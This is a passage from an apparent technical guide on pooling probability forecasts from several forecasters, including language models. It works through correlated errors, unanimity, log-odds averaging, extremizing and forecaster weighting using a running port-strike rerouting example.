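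Spiro contrasts the 0.77 with a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, citing a 2014 paper by Mannes, Soll and Larrick. This range can't describe Metaculus forecasters measured in the same way. Averaging a large crowd's forecasts cancels independent errors, leaving an error variance of roughly the correlation times the error variance of one member. For a crowd with a score of 0.084, a correlation of 0.3 would imply that the typical member scored about 0.28, which is worse than always forecasting 50%. If the typical member scored a more plausible 0.15, the correlation would be about 0.56. The models' errors may well be more correlated than people's, but Spiro's claim that the correlation is three to five times higher rests on an unfair comparison.

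### Comparing forecasts with a reference

An agent can remove most of the effect of luck by measuring errors against a strong reference forecast, such as a prediction-market price, instead of the outcome. In the example with independent errors of 10 points, if the reference misses the true chance by 5 points, the measured correlation falls from 0.94 to 0.20 (0.0025/0.0125). The remaining correlation arises because any error in the reference adds the same amount to both forecasters' measured errors.

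For A, B and C, the agent would proceed as follows:

1. Collect corrected forecasts for past questions that all three answered on the same day.
2. Subtract a reference forecast from that same day. A later one would include news that none of the forecasters could have known, which would bring back some of the shared luck.
3. Calculate the correlation between each pair of forecasters' differences, and average the three correlations.

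Measuring how far each forecast differs from a reference, such as a market price, works on questions that haven't resolved yet, so the agent can collect data faster. But the reference must be independent of the forecasters. If they copy the market price, their differences from it will be close to zero even when the price is wrong. And if the market price reflects the same false report that misled the forecasters, subtracting it removes the shared error the agent is trying to detect.

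Estimating the correlation also takes a fair amount of data. With 100 independent questions and a measured correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.35 to 0.65, so the three forecasters could be equivalent to as few as 1.3 independent ones or as many as 1.8.

Without a good reference, the agent can use outcomes and subtract an estimate of luck's effect, as in the calculation for Spiro's models. CAPA doesn't solve the problem, because Goel and colleagues designed it for questions with a fixed answer. Two perfect forecasters who give 20% to events that happen 20% of the time would have a CAPA of 0.26 even though they share no mistakes.

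Kim and colleagues counted how often two models gave the same wrong answer. That works for questions with several wrong answers but is useless for a strike forecast, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so two wrong forecasters always agree. The agent can instead compare how often B is wrong when A is wrong with how often B is wrong overall, as with the 77% and 19% in Kota's study. It could count a forecast as wrong when it falls on the wrong side of the 50% threshold for rerouting. Some shared errors will still be due to luck, since two perfect forecasts of 70% for the same event are both on the wrong side 30% of the time.

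### When every forecaster is wrong

Correlations between pairs of forecasters' errors can't show how often the whole group is wrong together. Suppose three forecasters are each wrong half the time, and each pair's errors are uncorrelated. If all three are independent, they are all wrong on one question in eight. But the same conditions hold if all three are wrong on a quarter of the questions, and in each remaining quarter a different forecaster is the only one wrong. In that case they are all wrong on one question in four. If right and wrong are swapped in this second case, the error rates and correlations stay the same, but the three are never all wrong together.

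*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured whether 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, make the same errors. Every model got the same 17 of 330 math problems wrong, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the average correlation between models predicted only 2.1%, and a version fitted to each pair separately predicted 2.3%.

Chen's explanation is that some questions mislead every model. For example, if 5% of disputes involve a false report that misleads every forecaster, they will all be wrong together in at least 5% of disputes, no matter how many the agent consults. The fitted statistical model doesn't include such events, so the rate of joint failure it predicts falls toward zero as the group grows. The actual rate was about the same as predicted for pairs of models, but 2.5 times the prediction for all 67. An agent with three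 forecasters can therefore rely on pairwise correlations more safely than one with dozens.

The 95% confidence interval for the 5.2% runs from 3.0% to 8.1%, and a few errors in the answer key would look like joint failures. The prediction also depends on using the right kind of correlation. The statistical model assumes a continuous scale behind each right or wrong answer, and the correlation on that scale was 0.78. The ordinary correlation between right and wrong answers was 0.53, and Chen mistakenly used it in an earlier version of the analysis. It predicts a joint failure rate of 0.16%, which makes the 5.2% look 32 times too high.

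Question format also affects how often all the models fail together. On 79 graduate-level science questions, the models never all failed when they could choose from a list of answers, but all of them were wrong on 10 when they had to write their own. With a list, at least one of many models will often guess right. Yes-or-no forecasts resemble multiple choice in this way, so the rates from open questions may not apply to them.

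For the port, the agent should record how often all three forecasters were on the wrong side of 50%, separately for missed strikes and false alarms. The agent needs many disputes before it can rule out joint failures. Chen found no joint failures among 130 multiple-choice science questions, which is still consistent with a rate of almost 3%.

### What unanimity shows

If forecasters are independent, unanimity is strong evidence. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, give the formula for K advisers who each answer a yes-or-no question correctly with probability p. When they all agree, they are right with probability

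1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^K)

Three independent advisers who are each right 80% of the time are right 98.5% of the time when they agree. This figure is correct if yes and no are equally likely beforehand, so an agent that starts from a 20% base rate has to adjust it.

Agreement among forecasters can be much weaker evidence if they share a source of error. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) studies this effect in police line-ups. In a fair line-up, a witness picks the suspect 52% of the time if the suspect is guilty and 13% of the time if not. In a badly run line-up, a witness picks the suspect 90% of the time either way. If 1% of line-ups are badly run and the suspect is as likely to be guilty as not, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94% with three unanimous witnesses. It then falls as more witnesses agree, because a long run of identical answers is more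 likely in a badly run line-up than in a fair one.

The same calculation works for strikes. Suppose a forecaster that is working normally predicts a strike before 70% of actual strikes and before 20% of settlements. In 5% of disputes, a false report makes every forecaster predict a strike regardless of what will happen. Starting from the 20% base rate, the probability of a strike when all forecasters predict one is:

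| Forecasters, all predicting a strike | No shared failure | 5% shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| 10 | above 0.99 | 0.28 |

With three forecasters, the agent should still reroute, but with far less confidence than if their errors were independent. With ten, it should leave the shipment where it is, because ten forecasters that each miss 30% of strikes would rarely all predict one unless something had misled them. How far the probability of a strike drops depends on that miss rate. If each forecaster caught 95% of strikes, all ten would often predict a real one, and their agreement would still leave the probability of a strike at 76%. Gunn and colleagues note that an ancient Jewish court followed similar reasoning and acquitted a defendant whom all its judges found guilty.

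In the tests of language models, unanimity was still evidence that an answer was right. Kohli's nine models all gave the same answer to 319 questions and were right on 90.9% of them, while majority votes were right on 72.0% of all questions. But if the models had been independent and similarly accurate, over 99.9% of their unanimous answers would have been right. In Kota's study, unanimous answers with high stated confidence were right 97.9% of the time and covered 47% of the questions. Those models were judging events that had already happened, so the agent can't expect the same accuracy from unanimous forecasts.

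Too much agreement can also reveal shared errors before any outcomes are known. Three independent advisers who are each right 80% of the time should disagree on 48% of questions. If they disagree on far fewer, they may be making the same mistakes, though easy questions would also reduce disagreement. Sasahara and colleagues use the term "dissent deficit" for the shortfall in disagreement that remains after allowing for difficulty and unequal accuracy. Kohli's models were unanimous on 32% of the questions, whereas nine independent models, each right about 68% of the time, would have been unanimous on about 3%. Differences in difficulty explain only part of the gap. With difficulty held fixed, chance alone would have produced an average correlation of 0.06 between the models' errors, compared with the 0.39 Kohli measured.

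The majority view is still useful when advisers disagree. In an example from Sasahara and colleagues, 14 independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time split 8 to 6. The majority is right with probability 84.5%, down from 93.8% before the agent saw the votes. Because the advisers are independent, six votes on each side cancel out, and the split is exactly as convincing as two advisers agreeing with nobody opposed.

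The most direct way to test how much agreement among A, B and C should count is to check how often strikes followed past deadlines for which all three had corrected forecasts of about 70%. If they had all relied on the same evidence, strikes should have followed about 70% of those deadlines. If each had found separate evidence, the share should be about 99.5%, given the 20% base rate. The closer the actual share is to 70%, the less weight the agent should give to their agreement.

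## Combining several forecasts into one probability

*Pooling* means combining several probabilities for one event into a single probability. The agent has corrected forecasts of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60 for the strike, and it could pool them in three simple ways:

- The mean is the sum of the forecasts divided by three, or 0.70.
- The median is the middle forecast, also 0.70. With an even number of forecasts, it is the mean of the middle two.
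- The log-odds average is the mean of the log odds (1.39, 0.85 and 0.41), or 0.88, converted back to a probability of 0.707.

The three rules nearly agree because the forecasts are close together. They can give very different answers when one forecaster is almost certain. In this table, A and B stay at 0.80 and 0.70 while C's forecast changes:

| C's forecast | Mean | Median | Log-odds average |
|---|---|---|---|
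| 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.17 |

With C at 1%, the agent would reroute the shipment if it used the median and leave it alone if it used the log-odds average. The mean is almost exactly at the threshold. If C's forecast were 0.1% instead, the median would stay the same, the mean would barely change, and the log-odds average would fall much further. That larger drop is right if C found a ratified contract but dangerous if C misread an article.

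A forecast of exactly 0 has log odds of negative infinity. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo et al., 2026) sets the pooled forecast to 0 if any forecaster says 0 and none says 1, so one careless forecaster can overrule all the others. An agent can instead replace the 0 with a small number, but the result then depends heavily on that number. If C says 0, replacing it with one in a million and averaging the log odds gives a pooled probability of 0.02, while replacing it with 1% gives 0.31. The agent should base the replacement on C's record, and a few hundred resolved forecasts can't show that C's zeros are wrong only once in a million times.

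In tests on language models, the choice among these rules has made little difference. For ten runs of the AIA system, Alur and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.1140 with the mean and 0.1138 with the median. Peng and colleagues pooled 1,121 pairs of models on ForecastBench questions. The mean was at least as accurate as both members in 66% of pairs, and the log-odds average in 61%. But the log-odds average came within 5% of the Brier score of the best model in the comparison group slightly more often (33% of pairs, against 31%). Many pairs share a model, so these gaps are weak evidence for either rule. They also applied their convention for forecasts of 0 and 1 to the mean, which removes one of the main differences between the two rules.

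They also tested the harmonic mean, which can give probabilities that don't add up to 1. For the port, it gives 0.69 for a strike and 0.28 for no strike.

The agent could also read the forecasters' reasoning and choose a number. Alur and colleagues had a language model do this with ten forecasts per question. It scored 0.1168, worse than the plain mean, because it gave too much weight to outliers. A model that had to pick the best of the ten forecasts scored 0.1191, which was worse again. Only the supervising agent, which did extra research, beat the mean.

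### What each rule preserves

Genest and Zidek (1986), in *Combining Probability Distributions*, surveyed the theory of pooling. One branch of it starts from properties that a sensible rule might have:

| | Mean | Median | Log-odds average |
|---|---|---|---|
| If all forecasters agree, the result is their shared forecast | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Splitting the event into parts doesn't change the result | Yes | No | No |
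| News has the same effect before and after pooling | No | Only with an odd number of forecasters | Yes |

The third row applies to yes-or-no events. The second row, which *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (2013) calls the marginalization property, matters when there are more than two outcomes. Suppose the agent asks separately about a short strike and a long one. A gives them 0.60 and 0.20, B gives 0.10 and 0.60, and C gives 0.40 and 0.20, so their totals are still 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60. The means for the two kinds of strike still add up to 0.70, but the medians add up to only 0.60.

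With several outcomes, the log-odds average becomes the *logarithmic pool*, which takes the geometric mean of the forecasts for each outcome and rescales the results to add up to 1. Pooling this way gives a total strike probability of 0.667, but pooling the three totals directly gives 0.707. According to *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021), the arithmetic mean, with equal or unequal weights, is the only method that both returns the shared forecast when all forecasts agree and calculates an event's pooled probability only from the forecasts for that event.

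The property in the third row is called *external Bayesianity*. Suppose some news is twice as likely before a strike as before a settlement. The forecasters can update on it before the agent pools their forecasts, or the agent can pool their old forecasts and then update the result. The log-odds average is the same either way, because the news adds ln 2 to every forecaster's log odds and therefore to their average. The mean, however, depends on the order. If the old forecasts were 0.80, 0.70 and 0.01, the result is 0.58 when the forecasters update first and 0.67 when the agent pools first.

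*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) recounts that no formula has both properties unless it simply copies one forecaster. The same paper describes an objection from Lindley and from Genest and Zidek that these tests are too strict, because a pooled probability isn't any one person's belief and needn't behave like one. This objection is reasonable for a committee's report but weaker here, because the agent will adopt the pooled number as its own belief and update it when news arrives.

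The choice of score can also favor a particular pooling rule. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) recounts a theorem that matches every proper score with the pooling rule that guarantees the largest gain over trusting a forecaster picked at random. That rule is the mean for the Brier score and the logarithmic pool (here, the log-odds average) for the log score. With the three port forecasts, whether or not there is a strike, the mean's Brier score will be 0.0067 better than the average of the three separate Brier scores, and the log-odds average's log score will be 0.016 better than the average of the three separate log scores.

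### Why an average can be too cautious

The mean, the median and the log-odds average always lie between the lowest and highest forecast. But if A, B and C each found different signs of a strike, someone who had seen all the signs might be more confident than any of them.

Averaging calibrated forecasts can produce a forecast that is not calibrated. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, illustrate this with a coin whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Two forecasters each see a different flip. A forecaster who sees heads should give a 2/3 chance of heads on the next flip. If both see heads, their average is still 2/3, but someone who had seen both flips would say 3/4. The next flip therefore lands heads 3/4 of the time when their average is 2/3, even though each forecaster is perfectly calibrated.

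Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that any weighted average of two or more different calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated and not decisive enough. The average therefore needs correcting even when the individual forecasts don't.

The usual correction is *extremizing*, which moves a probability away from 50% by multiplying its log odds by a factor above 1. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) argues for it.

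One reason is that the probability scale is compressed near 0 and 1, so random errors pull the mean toward 50%. Suppose the evidence justifies 95%, but one forecaster's log odds are too high by 2 and another's are too low by 2. They state 99% and 72%, and the mean is 86%. Averaging their log odds instead gives 95%. The median also avoids the problem when there are many forecasters and errors in both directions are equally common.

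The other reason the mean, the median and the log-odds average are too cautious is that forecasters hold separate evidence. Each one sensibly stays closer to the base rate because it may be missing something, but the group as a whole is missing less.

An agent can use past questions to tell the two effects apart. If the mean needs a larger factor than the median, compression is probably part of the reason. If the median also needs a factor above 1, and the agent has already corrected each forecaster's hedging, separate evidence is the more likely explanation.

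Extremizing away from 50% is wrong when the base rate is far from 50%. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* (2016) explains that forecasts should instead be moved away from the prior probability, which for the port is the 20% base rate. Satopää and Ungar (2015) also move a weighted average away from the overall mean, because averaging doesn't combine the forecasters' information. If A, B and C had all said 40%, each would have found evidence for a strike. Multiplying the log odds by 1.73 would lower the forecast to 33%, as if they had found evidence against one. Multiplying the shift in log odds from the base rate by 1.73 would raise it to 58%, enough to justify rerouting.

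### How far to go

The right amount of extremizing depends on how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps. A simple model gives an exact answer.

Suppose all n forecasters start from the same prior, and each receives a *signal*, a single number that summarizes its evidence. The signals are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Their mean is μ if a strike is coming and −μ if it isn't. Given the outcome, every pair of signals has a correlation of ρ.

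1. A forecaster with signal s compares how likely that signal is before a strike and before a settlement. The ratio of the two normal densities is e^(2μs), so its log odds shift from the prior by 2μs.
2. Since the forecasters are equally good and equally correlated, the average signal contains everything that the group knows about the strike. Its variance is v = (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, as for the average error of correlated forecasters.
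3. The average signal therefore justifies a shift of 2μ × (average signal)/v. This equals the sum of the individual shifts divided by 1 + (n − 1)ρ.

The pooled forecast is then

combined log odds = prior log odds + (sum of shifts) / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The prior log odds for the port are −1.39. The corrected forecasts are above the prior by 2.77 for A, 2.23 for B and 1.79 for C, or 6.80 in total.

| ρ | Divisor | Combined shift | Probability of a strike |
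|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 6.80 | 0.996 |
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 4.86 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.40 | 0.88 |
| 0.8 | 2.6 | 2.61 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.27 | 0.71 |

At ρ = 1, the three forecasters have the same evidence and the formula reduces to the log-odds average. At ρ = 0, it adds all the shifts, which theorists call the *multiplicative pool*. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022) lists unanimity among the properties of the linear and logarithmic pools but not of this one. The lack of unanimity makes sense when the evidence is separate, because three independent forecasts of 0.70 should leave the agent more confident than one.

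Equivalently, the formula multiplies the average shift by the effective number of forecasters. With ρ = 0.5, this multiplier never exceeds 2, so even a thousand forecasters with the same average shift would justify a probability of only 0.96.

The agent would reroute at any ρ in the table, because its threshold is 50%. If rerouting cost 54,000, the threshold would be 90%, and the agent should reroute only if ρ is below about 0.45.

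Model uncertainty can make ρ matter at the original price too. In the example of the secret talks, mixing the mean of 0.70 equally with the base rate of 0.20 gave 0.45, so the agent did not reroute the shipment. Using 0.88 in place of the mean gives 0.54, so the agent reroutes it. If ρ is above about 0.73, the result falls below 0.50 again.

To estimate ρ, the agent should calculate the correlation between the forecasters' shifts among past strikes, do the same among past settlements, and average the two. The correlation of 0.77 that Spiro measured between models' errors is a different quantity, because errors also depend on how events happened to turn out. The agent could also skip ρ and choose the multiplier on the average shift, between 1 and n, that gives the best log score on past questions. This has the advantage of testing the pooled forecast itself.

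Too large a multiplier can make the forecast less accurate. Moving a forecast from 0.71 to 0.88 improves its expected Brier score only if the true chance of a strike is above the midpoint, about 0.79. If the port settles, the move worsens the score from 0.50 to 0.78.

The model also leaves out rare failures that affect every forecaster at once. In the model, if the forecasters' average log-odds are above those of the base rate, another forecast equal to that average always raises the pooled probability, as long as ρ is below 1. But if a false report may have misled everyone, further agreement can eventually lower the probability, as in the police line-ups. An agent with many forecasters should therefore be more cautious than the formula implies.

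### The fixed factor of √3

Some forecasters skip estimating the overlap and use a fixed factor, such as the √3 that the AIA system takes from a theorem by Neyman and Roughgarden. Sevilla tentatively recommended a factor based on the same theorem for the log-odds average in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* (2021), after it did well on Metaculus questions. He warned, however, that the theorem doesn't clearly apply to log-odds averages.

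Neyman and Roughgarden's theorem is about estimates of a quantity, such as next year's economic growth, and it adjusts the plain mean:

pooled estimate = prior + d × (mean − prior)

The factor d increases with the number of forecasters, from 1.29 for two to 1.42 for three and 1.62 for ten, and approaches √3. Using √3 in this formula for the port would give 0.20 + 1.73 × 0.50, or 1.07, which isn't a possible probability. The correct factor for three forecasters gives 0.91.

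The theorem also assumes that the forecasters' evidence has diminishing returns. More precisely, learning one more forecaster's signal must never make it harder for any group of forecasters to predict what another group believes. This assumption fails if, for example, two forecasters each see a different coin flip and the event happens only if the flips differ. Each can only forecast 50%, so no pooling rule can recover the answer from their forecasts, even though the two flips together determine it.

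Within these limits, Neyman and Roughgarden chose d to give the best worst-case guarantee they could prove. They measure a rule's improvement over the prior as a share of the improvement that someone who knows every signal would achieve. For three forecasters, trusting one at random guarantees 33% of that improvement, averaging guarantees 52%, and extremizing guarantees 60%. Unless an agent has a good estimate of ρ, d has to be a compromise, because the best value is 1 for identical signals and can be n for independent ones.

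The effect of multiplying log odds by √3 depends on the point they are measured from. Multiplying the port's average log odds by √3 gives 0.82, while multiplying that average's shift from the base rate gives 0.93. Sevilla suggested the second approach, more hesitantly, for cases where historical rates are available and fairly stable. With ρ = 0.5, the correlated-signals formula gives 0.88, between the two.

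Using a factor above 1 also breaks external Bayesianity. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) shows that this property requires the weights on the forecasts to add up to 1. If all three forecasters have read the same news and it doubled their odds, multiplying their log odds by √3 treats the news as if it had multiplied the odds by 3.3. If the agent knows about such shared news, it should add the news to the prior and measure each forecaster's shift from that updated prior.

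### Copies of one model

Ten runs of one model share their training and usually much of their evidence. Fortuna and Bertalanič found a correlation of 0.91 between the errors in one model's repeated estimates of quantities. If ρ were equally high for probability forecasts, and ten runs of B averaged 0.70, the multiplier would be only 1.09 and the pooled forecast 0.74. A multiplier of √3 would move the forecast further from the base rate, to 0.92.

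Yet the AIA system got its best Brier score with a factor of 2.27, higher than the 1.72 that worked best for the superforecasters' median. Ten runs of one system are unlikely to have held more separate evidence than a group of people. More plausibly, each run hedged, and most of the factor corrected for that. Some of it may also come from the runs' separate searches, or from chance, since Alur and colleagues found the 2.27 on the same questions they used for scoring.

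The agent can't tell from the size of the factor which fault it corrects. Alur and colleagues prove that extremizing a log-odds average is the same calculation as applying Platt scaling to it without an intercept, so an agent can easily correct the same hedging twice. The agent has already used a slope of 1.73 to raise B's forecast from 0.62 to 0.70. If it then ran B ten times, got an average of 0.62 and applied both that slope and an extremizing factor of √3, the result would be 0.81.

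The agent can avoid this by working in a fixed order:

1. Average the runs of each forecaster first, so that ten runs of B count as one forecaster.
2. Correct that average with a slope fitted to past averages of the same number of runs. If the forecaster's developer already extremizes its output, the fitted slope will allow for that.
3. Calculate each corrected forecast's shift from the prior, and combine the shifts using a ρ or a multiplier estimated from corrected forecasts.
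4. On questions not used for any of the fitting, fit one more slope to the pooled forecast's shift from the prior. It should be close to 1.

A slope clearly below 1 in the last step means pooling shifts the probability too far, perhaps because the agent has underestimated ρ. If the slope were 0.8, for example, the port's combined shift should have been 2.72 instead of 3.40, which would lower the probability of a strike from 0.88 to 0.79.

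## Choosing which forecasters to include and how much each should count

So far, A, B and C have counted equally in the pooled forecast. If B has the best track record, the agent might do better to give B more weight or leave A out. It might also consider paying for a fourth forecaster. These choices depend on how accurate the forecasters are and how much their errors differ.

### What an average gains from disagreement

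Krogh and Vedelsby published an identity in 1994 that separates accuracy from disagreement. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, use it to explain which language models make a good team. For the mean of any set of forecasts,

squared error of the mean = average squared error of the members − spread

where the spread is the average squared distance between the members' forecasts and their mean.

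For the port's corrected forecasts of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60, the spread is (0.01 + 0 + 0.01)/3, or 0.0067. The spread doesn't depend on the outcome, so the mean's advantage over the average member is the same whether or not there is a strike.

The identity doesn't guarantee that the mean will beat the best member. If there were a settlement, C would have a Brier score of 0.36, better than the mean's 0.49. Spread also has no value by itself, since adding a forecaster that answered at random would increase the spread but would usually increase the average error by more.

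### Whether to add a fourth forecaster

Suppose the errors of A, B and C, measured from the true chance of a strike, each have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and a correlation of 0.5 with one another. Counting each forecaster's error variance as 1, their mean has an error variance of 0.67. The agent could add a fourth forecaster, D, and count all four equally:

| Forecaster D | Error variance of the mean |
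|---|---|
| None | 0.67 |
| Copy of B | 0.69 |
| As accurate as the others, correlation 0.5 | 0.63 |
| Twice the error variance, correlation 0.5 | 0.77 |
| Twice the error variance, correlation 0.1 | 0.55 |

A much less accurate forecaster helps most here, because its errors are unlike the others'. In general, adding D to the mean of n forecasters reduces the error if

v + 2n × c < (2n + 1) × V

where V is the error variance of the current mean, v is D's error variance, and c is the covariance between D's error and the current mean's.

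Even D, the best candidate in the table, lowers the expected Brier score by only about 0.0011. If each 0.01 reduction is worth 300 per shipment, each of D's forecasts would be worth about 34.

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) prove in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* that, for yes-or-no questions, the best team of a given size consists of the most accurate models if the models' errors are independent. This rule can fail when errors are correlated, so the paper instead builds the team one model at a time, always adding the model whose answers provide the most new information given the models already in the team. This method did better than picking the most accurate models on medical questions, general-knowledge questions and movie reviews.

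They also calculate that if each model is right 80% of the time and the correlation between models is 0.5 on the continuous scale underlying their right and wrong answers, even an unlimited number of models will be wrong about 12% of the time. The real error rate may be higher, because Chen found that a statistical model of this kind underestimated how often 67 language models all failed together.

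### The best weights for two forecasters

Bates and Granger worked out in 1969 how to weight two forecasters whose errors average zero. If their errors have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and a correlation of ρ, the weight on the first that minimizes the error variance is

w = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

and the other forecaster gets 1 − w. With standard deviations of 1 and 1.2, this gives:

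| Correlation | Weight on the better forecaster | Error variance, best weights | Error variance, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 0.7 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| 0.9 | 1.29 | 0.98 | 1.15 |

The better forecaster alone has an error variance of 1. Equal weights are nearly as good as the best weights when the correlation is low, but when it is 0.7, the agent would do better using only the better forecaster.

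At a correlation of 0.9, the worse forecaster gets a weight of −0.29. Its weight is negative whenever the correlation is above σ₁/σ₂, which is 0.83 here, because the two forecasters then make mostly the same errors, but the worse one's are larger. If the better forecaster gives 0.60 and the worse one gives 0.70, both are probably too high, and the formula gives 0.57. Turkmen and colleagues find the same effect in their theory, where knowing a group's pattern of errors can help recover the right answer.

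A negative weight is rarely worth the risk. In this example it reduces the error variance by only 2% compared with ignoring the worse forecaster. But if the true correlation is 0.5, the same weights give an error variance of 1.33, compared with 0.91 for equal weights.

The agent can calculate the Bates–Granger weights from forecast minus outcome. Luck inflates the correlation between these errors, but it adds the same amount to both variances and to the covariance ρσ₁σ₂, so it cancels out of the formula. It doesn't cancel in a common shortcut, which ignores the correlation and weights each forecaster by 1/σ². If two forecasters have error standard deviations of 10 and 12 points, the shortcut should give the better one a weight of 0.59. But if the true chance of a strike is 20% at every deadline, luck adds 0.16 to both Brier scores, and an agent that used those scores in place of σ² would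 get a weight of 0.51.

### Why equal weights so often win

Economists have long found that a plain average of forecasts often beats an average with fitted weights, a result they call the *forecast combination puzzle*. Smith and Wallis argued in 2009 that the main cause is error in estimating the weights. The best possible weights are at least as good as equal ones, but an agent has to estimate them from a limited number of past questions.

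With k forecasters and weights that add up to 1, the agent has to estimate k − 1 numbers. Fitting them to n independent questions worsens the expected Brier score on new questions by about

(k − 1) × B/n

where B is the Brier score that the best weights would achieve. If the best weights would improve on equal weights by G, fitting helps on average only when n is greater than

n₀ = (k − 1) × B/G

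In the example with error standard deviations of 10 and 12 points and a correlation of 0.5, the best weights lower the Brier score by only 0.0004. B is about 0.169 with luck included, so n₀ is about 430 questions. If the agent could observe the true chance of each strike instead of only the outcome, 22 questions would be enough.

The number of questions needed grows with the number of forecasters. For the same B and G, ten forecasters would need nine times as many questions as two. Fitting weights is most worthwhile when the agent has many resolved questions and only a few forecasters, whose accuracy differs widely.

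### Fitted weights for language models

Those conditions mostly hold in Peng and colleagues' study, where fitted weights did much better than equal ones. The researchers fitted two coefficients for each pair of language models, using about half of the pair's shared ForecastBench questions (at least 500), and tested them on the other half.

| Pairs in which the pooled forecast was at least as accurate as both members | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
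|---|---|---|
| Mean | 66% | 96% |
| Log-odds average | 61% | 91% |

The fitted mean had a better Brier score than the plain mean in 949 of the 1,121 pairs.

An agent should expect a smaller gain. The researchers divided the questions at random instead of by date, so they used some later outcomes to fit weights for earlier forecasts. Parts of the same combined question could also fall in both halves, which would make the test easier.

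Their coefficients also don't have to add up to 1. For one pair, the fitted coefficients were 0.53 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.13 for GPT-4o, so the pooled forecast is 40% when both models forecast 60%. Such coefficients correct a lean toward "yes" as well as weighting the models. In the five groups of models where the researchers saw the clearest gains, the best pair's coefficients totaled 0.66 to 0.79. In the seven groups that include the newer Claude Haiku 4.5, the total was 0.99 to 1.06. An agent that has already corrected each forecaster for this lean can't gain from correcting it again.

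To test whether recalibration explained the gains, Peng and colleagues applied Platt scaling to each model separately. The best recalibrated model matched the best pair in only 2 of the 16 groups. This suggests that combining models has benefits beyond recalibration, but the comparison favors pairs. They picked the best pair and the best recalibrated model by their test scores, and the largest group had 136 pairs but only 17 single models.

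Picking pairs by test score also inflates the paper's main result, that a pair of weaker models can match or beat the strongest model in the group. The best pair did so in 11 of the 16 groups, but only 28% of all pairs did. The count was similar for larger teams, at 12 groups with three models and 11 with four or five. A pair with a lower combined input price than the strongest model matched or beat it in only 2 groups.

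Fitted weights also helped in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, which combined outside forecasts (from markets, crowds and statistical models) with those of four language models that had no search tools. The best language model alone had a Brier score 25% worse than the recalibrated outside forecast, but the combination scored 3.4% better than the outside forecast. Forbidding negative weights reduced that gain by about a quarter. More flexible machine-learning methods were not statistically significantly better. On 1,173 later questions, the gain in Brier score was 0.0023, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0004 to 0.0049, so the improvement may not last.

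In the same study, the possible gain from mixing forecasts fell from 0.0015 to 0.0007 when the models saw the outside forecast before making their own. An agent should therefore collect each forecast before showing the forecaster anyone else's.

Fitted weights also beat both sources when Alur and colleagues mixed the AIA system's forecasts with market prices, but they probably added little to equal weights. The system scored 0.126 and the price 0.111, while a mixture with a weight of 0.33 on the system and 0.67 on the price scored 0.106. Krogh and Vedelsby's identity also holds for weighted averages, so we can use it to estimate the score for equal weights. With two forecasts weighted w and 1 − w, the spread is w(1 − w) times the squared gap between them. Given the three scores, the average squared gap was about 0.045, so equal weights would have scored about 0.107.

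### Small teams of different models

Aitchison and colleagues, who work at the forecasting company Mantic, asked which models an agent should consult if it can obtain only five forecasts. They gave five models the same research on each of 113 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament. They then scored all 101 combinations of five forecasts that included no more than three from any one model.

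The best team had two forecasts from a version of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that the researchers had trained to forecast, and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. It had none from Kimi K2.5. To see which members mattered most, the researchers removed each model in turn and found the best team without it:

| Model removed | Loss in score |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 1.7 |
| Trained gpt-oss-120b | 0.6 |
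| GPT-5 | under 0.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | under 0.1 |

On this scale, always forecasting 50% scores 0 and perfect forecasts score 100. Grok 4 was only the third-best model on its own, but its forecasts differed more from those of the other leading models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made such similar forecasts that either could replace the other.

The evidence for Grok's special value is weak, because the researchers used the same questions to choose the teams and to score them. They also treat the order of the models as robust without giving confidence intervals. If the difference between two teams' scores has a standard deviation of 10 points from question to question, the standard error of the average difference over 113 questions is about 0.9, so the gap between 1.7 and 0.6 could easily be due to chance.

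Metaculus avoids this problem by using separate questions to choose its bot teams. In spring 2026, the top bot alone trailed the professionals by 4.5 points per question. Teams of two to ten bots trailed by about 2 points, and larger teams did worse. The differences among the small teams were too noisy to show which size was best.

The pattern was clearer in summer 2026, when the top ten bots nearly tied with the professionals, but Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots trailed them by 12.08 points. The team's forecast for a yes-or-no question was the median of its members' forecasts, which limits the influence of a few extreme bots but doesn't help when most of the team is less accurate.

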